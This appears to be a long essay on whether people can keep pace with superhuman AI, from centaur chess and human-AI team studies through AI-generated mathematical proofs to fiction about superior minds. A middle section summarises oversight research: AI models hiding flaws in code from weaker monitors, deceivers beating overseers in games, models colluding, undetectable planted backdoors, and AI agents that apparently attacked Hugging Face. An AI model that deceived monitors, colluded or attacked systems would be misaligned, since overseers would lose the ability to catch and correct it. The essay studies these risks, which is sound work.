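People may still judge some things better than the AI systems of late 2026, while those systems read, write and calculate far faster, so combining the two seems natural. The condition "without machine help" rules this out. In chess, that removes nearly all of the pair's playing strength, since a novice who copied Stockfish's moves from a phone would be the heavy favourite against Magnus Carlsen.

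The novice would not understand the moves, though, and could not spot a bad one. This hardly matters in chess, since Stockfish only looks for good moves. But in a conflict with an AI, people would need to know whether to trust their own machines' advice.

### Centaur teams

A centaur team is a person and a machine making decisions together. Garry Kasparov introduced the idea to top-level chess in 1998, when he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. The León match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

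In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. About 50 teams from 20 countries played in the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and grandmasters and leading computer teams joined at the next stage. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. By the Elo formula, the stronger of them could expect to score about one point in 200 games against a grandmaster rated 2600. In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton describe winning the $10,000 first prize.

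Kasparov later credited their skill at making their computers examine the right positions deeply, which mattered more than the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. But this method worked because the engines of 2005 had faults that a careful user could find and correct.

As chess engines have improved, the evidence that people still add something has weakened. Kevin Kelly reported that centaurs (teams of humans and engines) won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle event and engines playing alone won 42, though these totals mean little without knowing how many of each took part. In correspondence chess, players may consult engines for days over a single move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. The draws could mean that people contribute nothing, or that the engines play so well that nobody can win, whatever a person contributes. Either way, a person who overrules a modern engine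 is usually making a mistake.

### When a person makes the machine worse

In "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together helped when the person was the better partner, but made the results worse when the AI was. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, although few of the experiments involved creative work.

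A weaker partner can make a team less accurate than the machine alone. Suppose a machine answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions, they will both be right on about 63 and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, and the machine will be right on 27 of those. If the person has the final say, the team beats the machine only if the person chooses the right answer in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79 per cent. Against a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, the person would need to choose correctly in nearly 98 per cent of disagreements, which very few people could do on questions they get wrong 30 per cent of the time.

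Most of the AI systems in those 106 experiments are now obsolete, but some later studies found the same problem. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors worked through decisions about patient care. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference tools, but not clearly higher than GPT-4 on its own.

Members of the public did much worse in an experiment that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026, in which 1,298 people in Britain decided what to do about medical symptoms described to them. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than people without the models. Users often left out symptoms that mattered, or didn't pick the correct suggestion from the model's reply. The models were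 already old by 2026, but a better model would still depend on what its user told it.

People can also be wrong about whether a machine is helping. METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them 19 per cent slower. Afterwards, the programmers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved a great deal, so they may no longer slow programmers down, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their effect.

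### Checking is sometimes easier than finding

A person can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. In 2020 researchers split RSA-250, a 250-digit number, into its two prime factors. The search used the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. Checking the result means multiplying two 125-digit numbers, which takes 15,625 (125 × 125) small multiplications by the school method. At five seconds each, a person with a pencil could finish in about 22 hours. Someone without a computer could therefore accept this answer even from a machine they didn't trust.

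A machine's plan for a conflict is rarely easy to check, because it has to work whatever the opponent does. Suppose a machine recommends a five-move plan in a chess game, with a prepared answer to every reply. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each time, someone checking the plan would have to go through 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines of play.

Some plans can't be checked before people have to decide on them. If an AI adviser recommends that a country join an alliance or move its chip factories, the harm might not appear for ten years, and by then the decision might be impossible to reverse. An answer can also pass every test and still contain something harmful. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains an AI model can plant a hidden trigger in it that no practical amount of testing would reveal.

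### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematicians have gone furthest in turning difficult answers into ones that are easy to check. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Most of the recent ones are written in a programming language called Lean. Writing formal proofs used to take experts years, but in September 2026 Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November the company could do it in 30 hours.

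The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released that month is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line every five seconds, day and night, would need 2.7 years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after one day. Volunteers confirmed that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the code ran without errors. They then put the statement in a separate file to make sure the code proved exactly that, and ran the proof through several independently written checking programs. These programs are ordinary software, so people who were unaided in the loose sense could do the same.

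Alpöge wrote that in the search for the proof, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the formal assumptions. Someone still has to check that the statement and the assumptions are the right ones. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In one, the program filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. The other succeeded only by assuming the two deepest theorems it needed.

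The code and the written argument can also differ. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but anyone who studied the paper to learn why would be studying a different argument.

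Similar methods could be useful in a conflict. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) suggests using them to prove that security policies work as intended under stated assumptions, or that critical software works correctly. People could then run code written by a machine they distrusted, provided they had checked what the proof covered. But proving that nobody can get into a system without a key gives little protection if an attacker can persuade a guard to hand over the key.

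### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than mathematicians could check. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs, although Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

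The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

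More errors could spread in the same way, because many of the manuscripts build on one another. One contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and that no one had confirmed either. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a search of 38 of the problem families for new methods, lists the proof among the headline results that most need human checking.

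Checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. According to Infobae, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but that some proofs would contain possibly serious errors. He was most worried about the results without Lean proofs, which were more than half of the total.

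Understanding the proofs has been slower still. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his own research, but he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it yet (Vedomosti, *FT*, 2026). In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said of the Riemann proof that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

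People can understand a machine's proof when enough experts work on it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 appeared with a paper by nine mathematicians who had verified the argument and rewritten it for human readers. Assigning nine different experts to each of the 372 problems would take more than 3,300 mathematicians.

People can safely use a proved theorem without understanding the proof, just as they can use the factors of RSA-250, but until they understand the proof, they need the machine for the next result as well. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in all 372 sets of results if they understood them. Depending on the machine would be a serious weakness in a conflict, because people might lose access to it or have reason to stop trusting it.

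### Learning a machine's ideas

People can still use an idea they learned from a machine after they switch the machine off. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people such ideas in "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero". AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked inside its network for patterns of activity that separated the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a second program could learn it from examples and if it seemed new to human chess.

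Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a fresh set. All four did better on the fresh set. The experiment used few puzzles and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the result is tentative evidence that people can learn a machine's ideas from its moves alone.

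Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had barely changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat the best human players. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than the old ones.

This kind of learning can make people stronger without making them as strong as the AI they learn from. After ten years of training with AI, Shin Jin-seo still needed two extra stones to beat KataGo. A superintelligence might also have ideas that take people longer to learn than a conflict lasts.

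### Whose side is the helper on?

Stockfish and Lean have no stake in how people use them, but an AI that advises people in a conflict with another AI might. If the adviser is much weaker than the opposing AI, the opponent may outmatch or deceive it. If it is strong enough to compete, people may be unable to tell whether it is working for them.

In "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side, the overseer, tries to catch or correct the other. They then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 Elo points stronger in general ability.

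| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game with an untrustworthy adviser | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap is half the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish, and the success rates fall further as the gap grows. The games are simplified and depend on the researchers' rules, so these exact figures wouldn't carry over to a real conflict. The large difference between debate and the other games is more informative, because it shows that a weaker overseer does best when the stronger side has to argue in the open against an opponent.

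People can also use a strong system without trusting it. In "AI Control" (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in them. The weaker GPT-3.5, which they treated as trustworthy, rated how suspicious each program was or rewrote it, and people examined a small number of the most suspicious ones. This caught more flaws than simpler methods did, while keeping much of the benefit of GPT-4's better programming. The approach works best when a person who sees a planted flaw would recognise it, but a superintelligence might plant flaws that nobody would recognise.

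The usual reply is that people wouldn't have to depend on one helper, because many systems built by different companies could check one another's work and report anything suspicious. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in an experiment where people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. When two AI models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, people chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

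Suppose each of ten AI systems catches half of all flaws. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss the same flaw only about once in a thousand. But if no current system can detect a tenth of the flaws, at least one in ten will be missed, however many of these systems people add. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so ten AI helpers may catch far fewer flaws than ten independent ones would.

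The systems might also cooperate with one another against people. Separate ownership makes this harder, and a single honest system might expose the rest if it could point to evidence that people can check. People who could never find a hidden flaw in a million lines of code might still recognise it if shown the line. This advantage disappears when the dispute is about a plan's long-term effects, which people could not check in advance, so they would have to decide which system to believe.

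Outsiders may also notice trouble before a system's owner does. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

### Enhancing people

People could also try to improve their own minds instead of relying on separate machines. Yudkowsky and Soares support this, but they don't think it would let people compete with AI. Their If Anyone Builds It article *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Ford Model T. A horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would have built the car long before.

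Their argument is about timing, and the figures for genetic selection support it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by about 11.5 points if genetic prediction were as accurate as theoretically possible. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the genetic knowledge of the time. Either way, the children would need about twenty years to grow up. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would increase by a factor of 10²⁰ over that period, though nobody expects that rate to last so long.

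Brain–computer interfaces could arrive sooner, because they would work in adults. They already help people with paralysis. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had communicated at 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. The gain for healthy people is less obvious, because they can already read words on a screen about as fast as their brains can take them in. If the brain itself limits deliberate human action to about ten bits a second, a faster connection won't remove that limit.

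*If Anyone Builds It* explains that an interface for loading knowledge directly into someone's mind would have to fit that knowledge in with the person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores these. Yudkowsky and Soares add that partial progress might help AI researchers before biologists could finish the work. Even with a working interface, people would still be far slower if an AI could do the same things ten thousand times faster.

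Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to pursue enhancement, because it might produce a few exceptional researchers who could prevent a contest with a superintelligence without having to outthink one. These researchers might, for example, work out how to build an AI that people can safely control, or find convincing evidence that nobody should build one yet. But selected children born in 2026 would not reach adulthood until the mid-2040s, so they could help only if people had already delayed superintelligence by other means. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't regard enhancement as a substitute for halting AI research.

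## How do writers portray minds greater than their own?

Nobody has yet produced the enhanced researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, but novelists have written about such people since before the First World War. Hardly anyone has met a mind far better than their own at everything, so most people's idea of one comes from stories, written by people who had to imagine it with ordinary minds.

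### Campbell's letter

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vernor Vinge wrote a story about a chimpanzee with a direct link to a government computer. He had planned to write about the first human with such a link. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that his younger sister listened to the whole plot and told him it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and save the important one, with a human hero, until the chimpanzee's story had made him famous.

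The chimpanzee, Norman, can remember anything in the files of the United States government, including the Library of Congress, but he has trouble finding the part he needs. When he tries to recall a password, a report on the mathematics of voice codes floods his mind instead. He steals a light aircraft and remembers the manual's warning against climbing steeply at low speed, but does it anyway. Norman has superhuman knowledge but not superhuman intelligence, so an eighteen-year-old could write him.

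John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the story, which appeared in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge never wrote the sequel about a human, but he tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter, as quoted in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge therefore suggested that a writer could keep superhuman characters offstage, show them as children or in disguise, or wait until they were senile, as one television comedy had done. Yudkowsky later turned the problem into Vinge's Law, which holds that a character can't be much smarter than the author, for the same reason that a novice can't predict all of a grandmaster's moves.

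### Cheating a little

Yudkowsky thinks an author can get around the rule to a limited extent, and Arbital lists three ways he suggests. One is to go back and plant what the hero will need. If the hero has to escape from a cell in chapter twenty, the author can put a magnet in his pocket in chapter three, and the hero will seem to improvise brilliantly with whatever he happens to have. Another is to set only puzzles the hero can solve, so that he seems able to cope with anything.

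Finally, the author decides what works. A real plan with many steps will probably go wrong somewhere, but a novelist can make every step succeed, and readers will credit the character's genius. Yudkowsky adds that all three methods still need some real thought to build on, and he blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on writers who do no such thinking.

Some working writers are more relaxed. *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the podcast Writing Excuses, recommends borrowing knowledge from experts and revealing a heist's real plan only after it has worked. It also says readers will accept that a character is very clever if the other characters react as if they are. This no doubt works on readers, but it doesn't require the character to do anything clever. According to a comment on a post by katydee (2014), Wildbow, a writer of long online serials, answered Yudkowsky's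 advice by saying that he just did what felt natural.

The novelist Larry Niven has observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. If an author works on a murder plot for 300 hours and the detective sees through it in ten seconds, the detective is thinking roughly 100,000 times as fast as the author, which would be an impressive speed superintelligence. But the solution contains nothing the author couldn't think of, and Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. An author can easily portray faster thinking by spending more time on the plot, but extra time doesn't help with ideas the author is unable to have.

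This gives a rough test for the works below. If a story spells out a superior character's reasoning, an ordinary person was able to write it, so the author can show at most speed, knowledge or good luck this way. The author can suggest anything beyond that only by leaving some of the reasoning out.

Writers can now borrow superhuman work from machines, but only in fields where machines already surpass people. A novelist writing about a superhuman chess player can copy the moves from Stockfish, and the chess will be far better than the novelist could play. The novelist still couldn't write what the player was thinking, because Stockfish gives moves and numbers but no reasons a person could put into a monologue.

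### Getting rid of the genius

J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is generally considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence. In a 2025 essay about it for Literary Hub, Ted Chiang says he thinks the idea depended on Darwin's theory of evolution. Europeans had long ranked living things from plants up to God, but nobody expected a creature to climb from one rank to the next. Once people saw evolution as a line of progress, they could imagine it continuing past humanity to something greater but not supernatural.

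Beresford's genius is Victor Stott. His father, a famous cricketer, wants a boy with no fixed habits he can train into a perfect bowler, but Victor is born with an enormous head and has no interest in cricket. Henry Challis, a rich landowner, lets Victor use his library and warns him that people who can't appreciate him can still resort to brute force. A local clergyman regards the boy as a dangerous heretic. Victor takes no precautions and dies before he has done much.

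The most effective passage comes later, when Challis describes what he concluded after a conversation with Victor, that people enjoy thinking only because they are ignorant, so perfect knowledge would be like death. Chiang doesn't believe this, and doubts any scientist does. The technique is still clever, because Beresford gives the reader Challis's terror instead of Victor's argument, and a frightened listener is much easier to write than a superhuman speech.

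Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) reads like a reply to Victor Stott's story, and its narrator even treats Victor as a historical person. Unlike Victor, John is practical. He learns to fight after meeting a bully, and after talking to an industrialist he sets out to get rich to become independent. He later finds other superhumans, most of whom have stayed hidden. They form a community, the world's governments decide it is a threat, and its members choose to die rather than fight the rest of the world.

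John's recorded feats are mostly those of a very able and rather cold human. At five he announces that he has finished with mathematics because he knows everything about it. Stapledon published this four years after Gödel's proof about the limits of arithmetic, so John sounds more like a bright child who has finished the textbook than a superhuman mathematician.

Chiang notes that early death became a common ending for such stories. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's *Seeds of Life*, the superhuman dies or degenerates before he can carry out his plan to conquer humanity. This ending lets the writer claim that the plan was tremendous without showing it, so readers can't judge whether it was any good.

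### Charlie Gordon's spelling

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* points out that a writer can also start with a mind much less intelligent than the reader's, so that the reader can follow its improvement. The best-known example is Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), expanded into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, has an experimental operation that has already made a mouse called Algernon much cleverer. He tells the story in progress reports.

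The early reports are full of spelling mistakes. Charlie describes how the men at work make him laugh, and the reader sees that they are laughing at him. As his spelling and grammar improve, he begins to notice what the reader has already noticed. For a while he understands about as much as the reader does, and then he understands more.

Keyes shows a real gap between minds in those first reports. The reader understands things that Charlie can't, although Charlie has every fact in front of him, and feels how helpless that makes him. But in these reports the reader is more intelligent than Charlie. Once Charlie becomes more intelligent than the reader, Keyes has to use other means. In a scene that Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) describes, Professor Nemur, who led the project, is explaining his theory of Charlie's original condition when Charlie asks about recent work that undermines it. Nemur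 has never heard of the work, which appeared a few days earlier in an Indian journal and hasn't been translated. Charlie is furious that the professors can't read the languages he can.

Charlie has beaten Nemur by reading more, which a translator could have helped Nemur to do. Later Charlie discovers why the effects of the operation will not last. Keyes uses the third of Yudkowsky's methods here, because the theory is correct only because the author says so. Charlie then loses everything he has gained, and the bad spelling returns. His decline is heartbreaking, and it also means that Keyes no longer has to portray a genius.

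In Thomas Disch's *Camp Concentration* (1968), the army gives prisoners a drug that makes them brilliant and slowly kills them. The narrator, a poet, starts out much cleverer than Charlie, and his prose becomes richer and harder as the drug takes effect. Difficult prose is an uncertain sign of intelligence, since a pretentious writer could produce it too. Disch is more convincing near the end, when the reader learns that the prisoners have been working on an escape. They communicated in a private language without words and built a machine that moves a dying inmate's mind into the body of one of the men in charge. The reader has seen some of this without understanding it, but the plan is easy to follow once someone explains it.

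### Inside a superhuman head

Chiang tried to narrate superintelligence from the inside in his story "Understand" (1991). After an accident leaves Leon Greco with severe brain damage, a drug called hormone K heals him and makes him far more intelligent. He takes more of it, escapes from the American authorities and devotes himself to finding patterns in everything he perceives. Bowdoin College's *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand* disputes the science, but the hormone mainly serves to start the story.

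Leon narrates in the present tense, in short, confident sentences that jump from one achievement to the next. He reads ordinary people's gestures and knows exactly what they want. He decides that existing languages are too limited and designs his own, in which a single enormous symbol could express what now takes a book. Chiang shows none of this language. He describes the effect of having such thoughts, and the quick pace helps the reader overlook that the thoughts themselves are missing.

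The concrete details are much more ordinary. Leon learns that a second superhuman exists when the prices of five of his shares fall slightly and the companies' one-letter codes form an anagram of his surname. The clue is clever, but five letters have only 120 arrangements, and anyone who does newspaper puzzles could solve it.

The other man, Reynolds, wants to use his intelligence to save the world, while Leon cares only about understanding. They fight, and Reynolds wins by speaking one word. Over time he has planted harmless-looking impressions in Leon's surroundings, and the word joins them into an instruction that destroys Leon's mind. Leon understands how it works only when it is too late to stop it.

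This part of the story best portrays a gap between minds. Leon has seemed unbeatable for forty pages, and the reader has begun to trust his judgement. Now he loses like a novice against a grandmaster, beaten by something he saw but didn't think about. Chiang could write this because he only had to imagine a trap and its victim, not how to build the trap.

### A machine gives a lecture

Stanisław Lem, a Polish novelist and essayist, portrayed a superior mind by letting it talk at length. In *Golem XIV*, which he began publishing in 1973 and expanded in 1981, the American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth loses interest in war, so the army gives it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists. Two of these lectures make up most of the book, with a foreword and an afterword by characters who knew the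 machine.

In the first lecture, which is about humanity, Golem argues that organisms exist only to pass on the genetic code. He calls people a late and clumsy product of evolution, and says its finest work was the first algae, which could live on sunlight. This was a remarkable lecture for a novelist to write in 1973, three years before Richard Dawkins made a similar argument about genes famous in *The Selfish Gene*. But Golem's ideas are Lem's, so Golem is only about as clever as Lem, who was one of the cleverest writers of the century.

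In *Golem XIV*, Stanisław Lem makes Golem believable as a greater mind by having it explain that it is talking down to its listeners. It has no personality of its own and puts one on for visitors, as an adult might use a special voice for small children. In its second long lecture, it says that minds can grow only by crossing a series of barriers, and that a mind that crosses one may never again be able to speak to those it left behind. Some time later, Golem stops answering. Its listeners never learn whether it has broken down, died or reached a higher level.

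Any fraud could claim that its real thoughts are too deep to share. Golem's silence is more persuasive because Golem had said beforehand what it might mean. The scientists have records of everything the machine told them, but they cannot tell success from failure.

### The view from below

Chiang's *The Evolution of Human Science* (2000) describes superior minds without showing one. The story, about three pages long, is an editorial in a scientific journal, written 25 years after the journal last received a report of original research. A gene therapy given to embryos has produced "metahumans", who do all the important science and share it directly from brain to brain. The journals printed translations at first, but even the most brilliant human readers found them puzzling.

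Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some study metahuman papers, and the editorial counts it as a success that experiments have confirmed one person's reading of some ten-year-old publications on genetics. Others take apart metahuman devices to learn the physical principles behind them. A third group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance and argues about strange neutrino signals from an accelerator under the Gobi Desert. They detect the neutrinos with a portable metahuman instrument that no human understands.

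Chiang doesn't invent any metahuman theories, which readers might have found disappointingly human. He shows the gap through what the best people still can't do after a quarter century of trying. The editor's cheerfulness makes the gap feel worse. He insists that the work is still worthwhile because metahumans might overlook something that matters to people, and he ends by pointing out that ordinary humans invented the technology that created metahumans.

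When a physicist's blog reposted the story in 2014, one reader asked whether mathematical proofs had already reached this point. The suggestion was premature, but it seems much less odd after mathematicians spent the autumn of 2026 trying to understand proofs by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The mathematicians have one advantage over Chiang's scientists, because the models write in human language and Lean code.

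Other writers place a bewildered observer among the greater minds. In Peter Watts's novel *Echopraxia* (2014), Daniel Brüks is the only unmodified human on a spaceship full of people with altered minds, according to a review in Strange Horizons. The reader knows only what Brüks knows, and he seldom understands why the others act as they do. This approach is honest about his limits, but it makes parts of the novel hard to follow. A bystander's confusion is also weak evidence of a greater mind, since people can be just as baffled by a bureaucracy or by a plot the author hasn't worked out.

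### From superhuman people to superhuman machines

Chiang describes in Literary Hub how superintelligent machines have largely replaced superhuman people in fiction since Vinge's 1993 essay. For most of the twentieth century, the superior being was usually a person, such as a mutant child or a volunteer in an experiment. A writer could end a story about Victor Stott by killing him, but that ending is harder to use for a superintelligence that arises from the whole world's technology.

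The change was less sudden than this suggests. Lem had already published *Golem XIV*, and in Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It answers that now there is. When one of them runs to switch it off, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Brown's story, which is under a page long, shows the machine's power rather than its intelligence, since killing a man with lightning doesn't require a superior mind.

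Science-fiction writers felt the difficulty early because their work depends on following technology into the future. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that more and more of them had hit "an opaque wall across the future". Even an interplanetary empire now seemed to belong to a time after superhuman minds had appeared, but the readers would still be human. He told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that this made him sad because interstellar empires were what he wanted to write about.

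### Intelligence that depends on where you are

Vinge mentioned two ways to avoid the problem in that interview. An author can have a huge disaster throw civilisation back to technology that readers understand, or can change the laws of nature, as Vinge did in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the novel, the galaxy is divided into zones, and how well anything can think depends on its distance from the centre. Minds hardly work near the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where human intelligence is possible but faster-than-light travel and truly intelligent machines are not. Both become possible further out, in the Beyond. Superhuman minds called Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend.

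The zones give Vinge good reasons to keep the Powers offstage. Most of them take little interest in the Beyond, and they can't come far into it without losing much of their intelligence. The story begins when researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive and release a hostile Power, the Blight. The reader follows its progress mostly through messages on a galactic news network, where distant civilisations argue about what it wants. Much of what they say is mistaken, and the reader has no better information than they do.

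The zones also let the reader feel a loss of intelligence, as Charlie Gordon's decline does. When a ship travels inward, its computers become less capable, translations turn clumsy, and the crew have to do work that the machines used to do. The only unfamiliar minds whose workings Vinge explains in detail, the Tines, are about as clever as people. Each Tine is a pack of four to eight doglike animals. A single animal can barely think, but a pack has one personality, which changes when a member dies.

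In the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the characters live in the Slow Zone and don't know the zones exist. They have failed for thousands of years to build intelligent machines and assume it can't be done, but the reader knows it can be done outside the Slow Zone. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* describes how this irony lasts through the long book and deepens at the end, when the survivors choose the wrong direction for their next journey. Knowing one fact thus lets the reader look down on brilliant people without being cleverer than they are.

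Vinge's treatment of the gap is among the more successful, partly because he almost never shows the Powers directly, which makes it plausible that they are far above humanity. However, nothing in known physics resembles the zones that keep the Powers away from humans, so there is little reason to expect a real superintelligence to be kept at a similar distance.

### Good company

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that writers often make superior minds cold and casually cruel, and suggests that they do so out of envy. Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist, did the opposite in his Culture novels (1987–2012). The Culture is a rich and peaceful civilisation that artificial Minds run for the benefit of everyone in it. The Minds control ships and artificial worlds, choose joke names such as *So Much For Subtlety*, and love to talk.

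In *Excession* (1996), Banks prints the messages that Minds send one another when a mysterious object appears in space. The Minds flatter, bicker, hide things and form a secret committee. Their exchanges are very funny and read like private letters between witty senior civil servants. Banks also says that Minds spend their free time exploring imaginary universes with different laws of physics, a pleasure no human could share. He mentions this without elaborating, as Chiang does with Leon's language.

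A Mind speaking to a human would use only a tiny part of its attention and would make itself agreeable, so its conversation is no evidence that it thinks like a person. This reasonably excuses the banter, but not the messages between Minds, which one would expect to be stranger.

When Banks shows a superior mind at work, he mostly shows its speed. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a warship wins a battle in a fraction of a second and then replays it in slow motion for its human passenger, which dramatizes Niven's observation. His other method is the hidden plan. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends a champion game player, Gurgeh, to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a very complicated game. Gurgeh thinks he is there to compete. He learns that the purpose of his visit was to bring down the empire only after it has fallen, and even then he doesn't learn everything about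 how he was recruited.

The reader can understand the whole scheme in a paragraph, so it is within human reach, and intelligence services have tried cruder versions. Banks conveys better than almost any other writer the experience of living with minds that have already thought of whatever one is about to suggest. His humans have little say in major decisions and are mostly content, because the Minds are fond of them. That fondness is an assumption, since intelligence alone doesn't determine what such minds would want.

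### Nobody inside

Banks's Minds are people with more of everything, but the aliens in Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) process information far better than humans do without being conscious. In the novel, the ship *Theseus* carries a small crew of altered humans to the edge of the solar system to investigate an alien vessel. The vessel contacts them first, and Classics of Science Fiction's *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2026) reproduces its message. The vessel gives its name as Rorschach, states the direction the crew is coming from and greets *Theseus* by name.

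Rorschach speaks fluent, colloquial English, and the crew take this for a breakthrough. The ship's linguist, Susan James, slowly realises that it doesn't understand anything it says. ForkLog traces the idea to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions, he assembles replies by following the rules, and those outside believe he understands Chinese. He is like a clerk who works through a chess program by hand without knowing chess.

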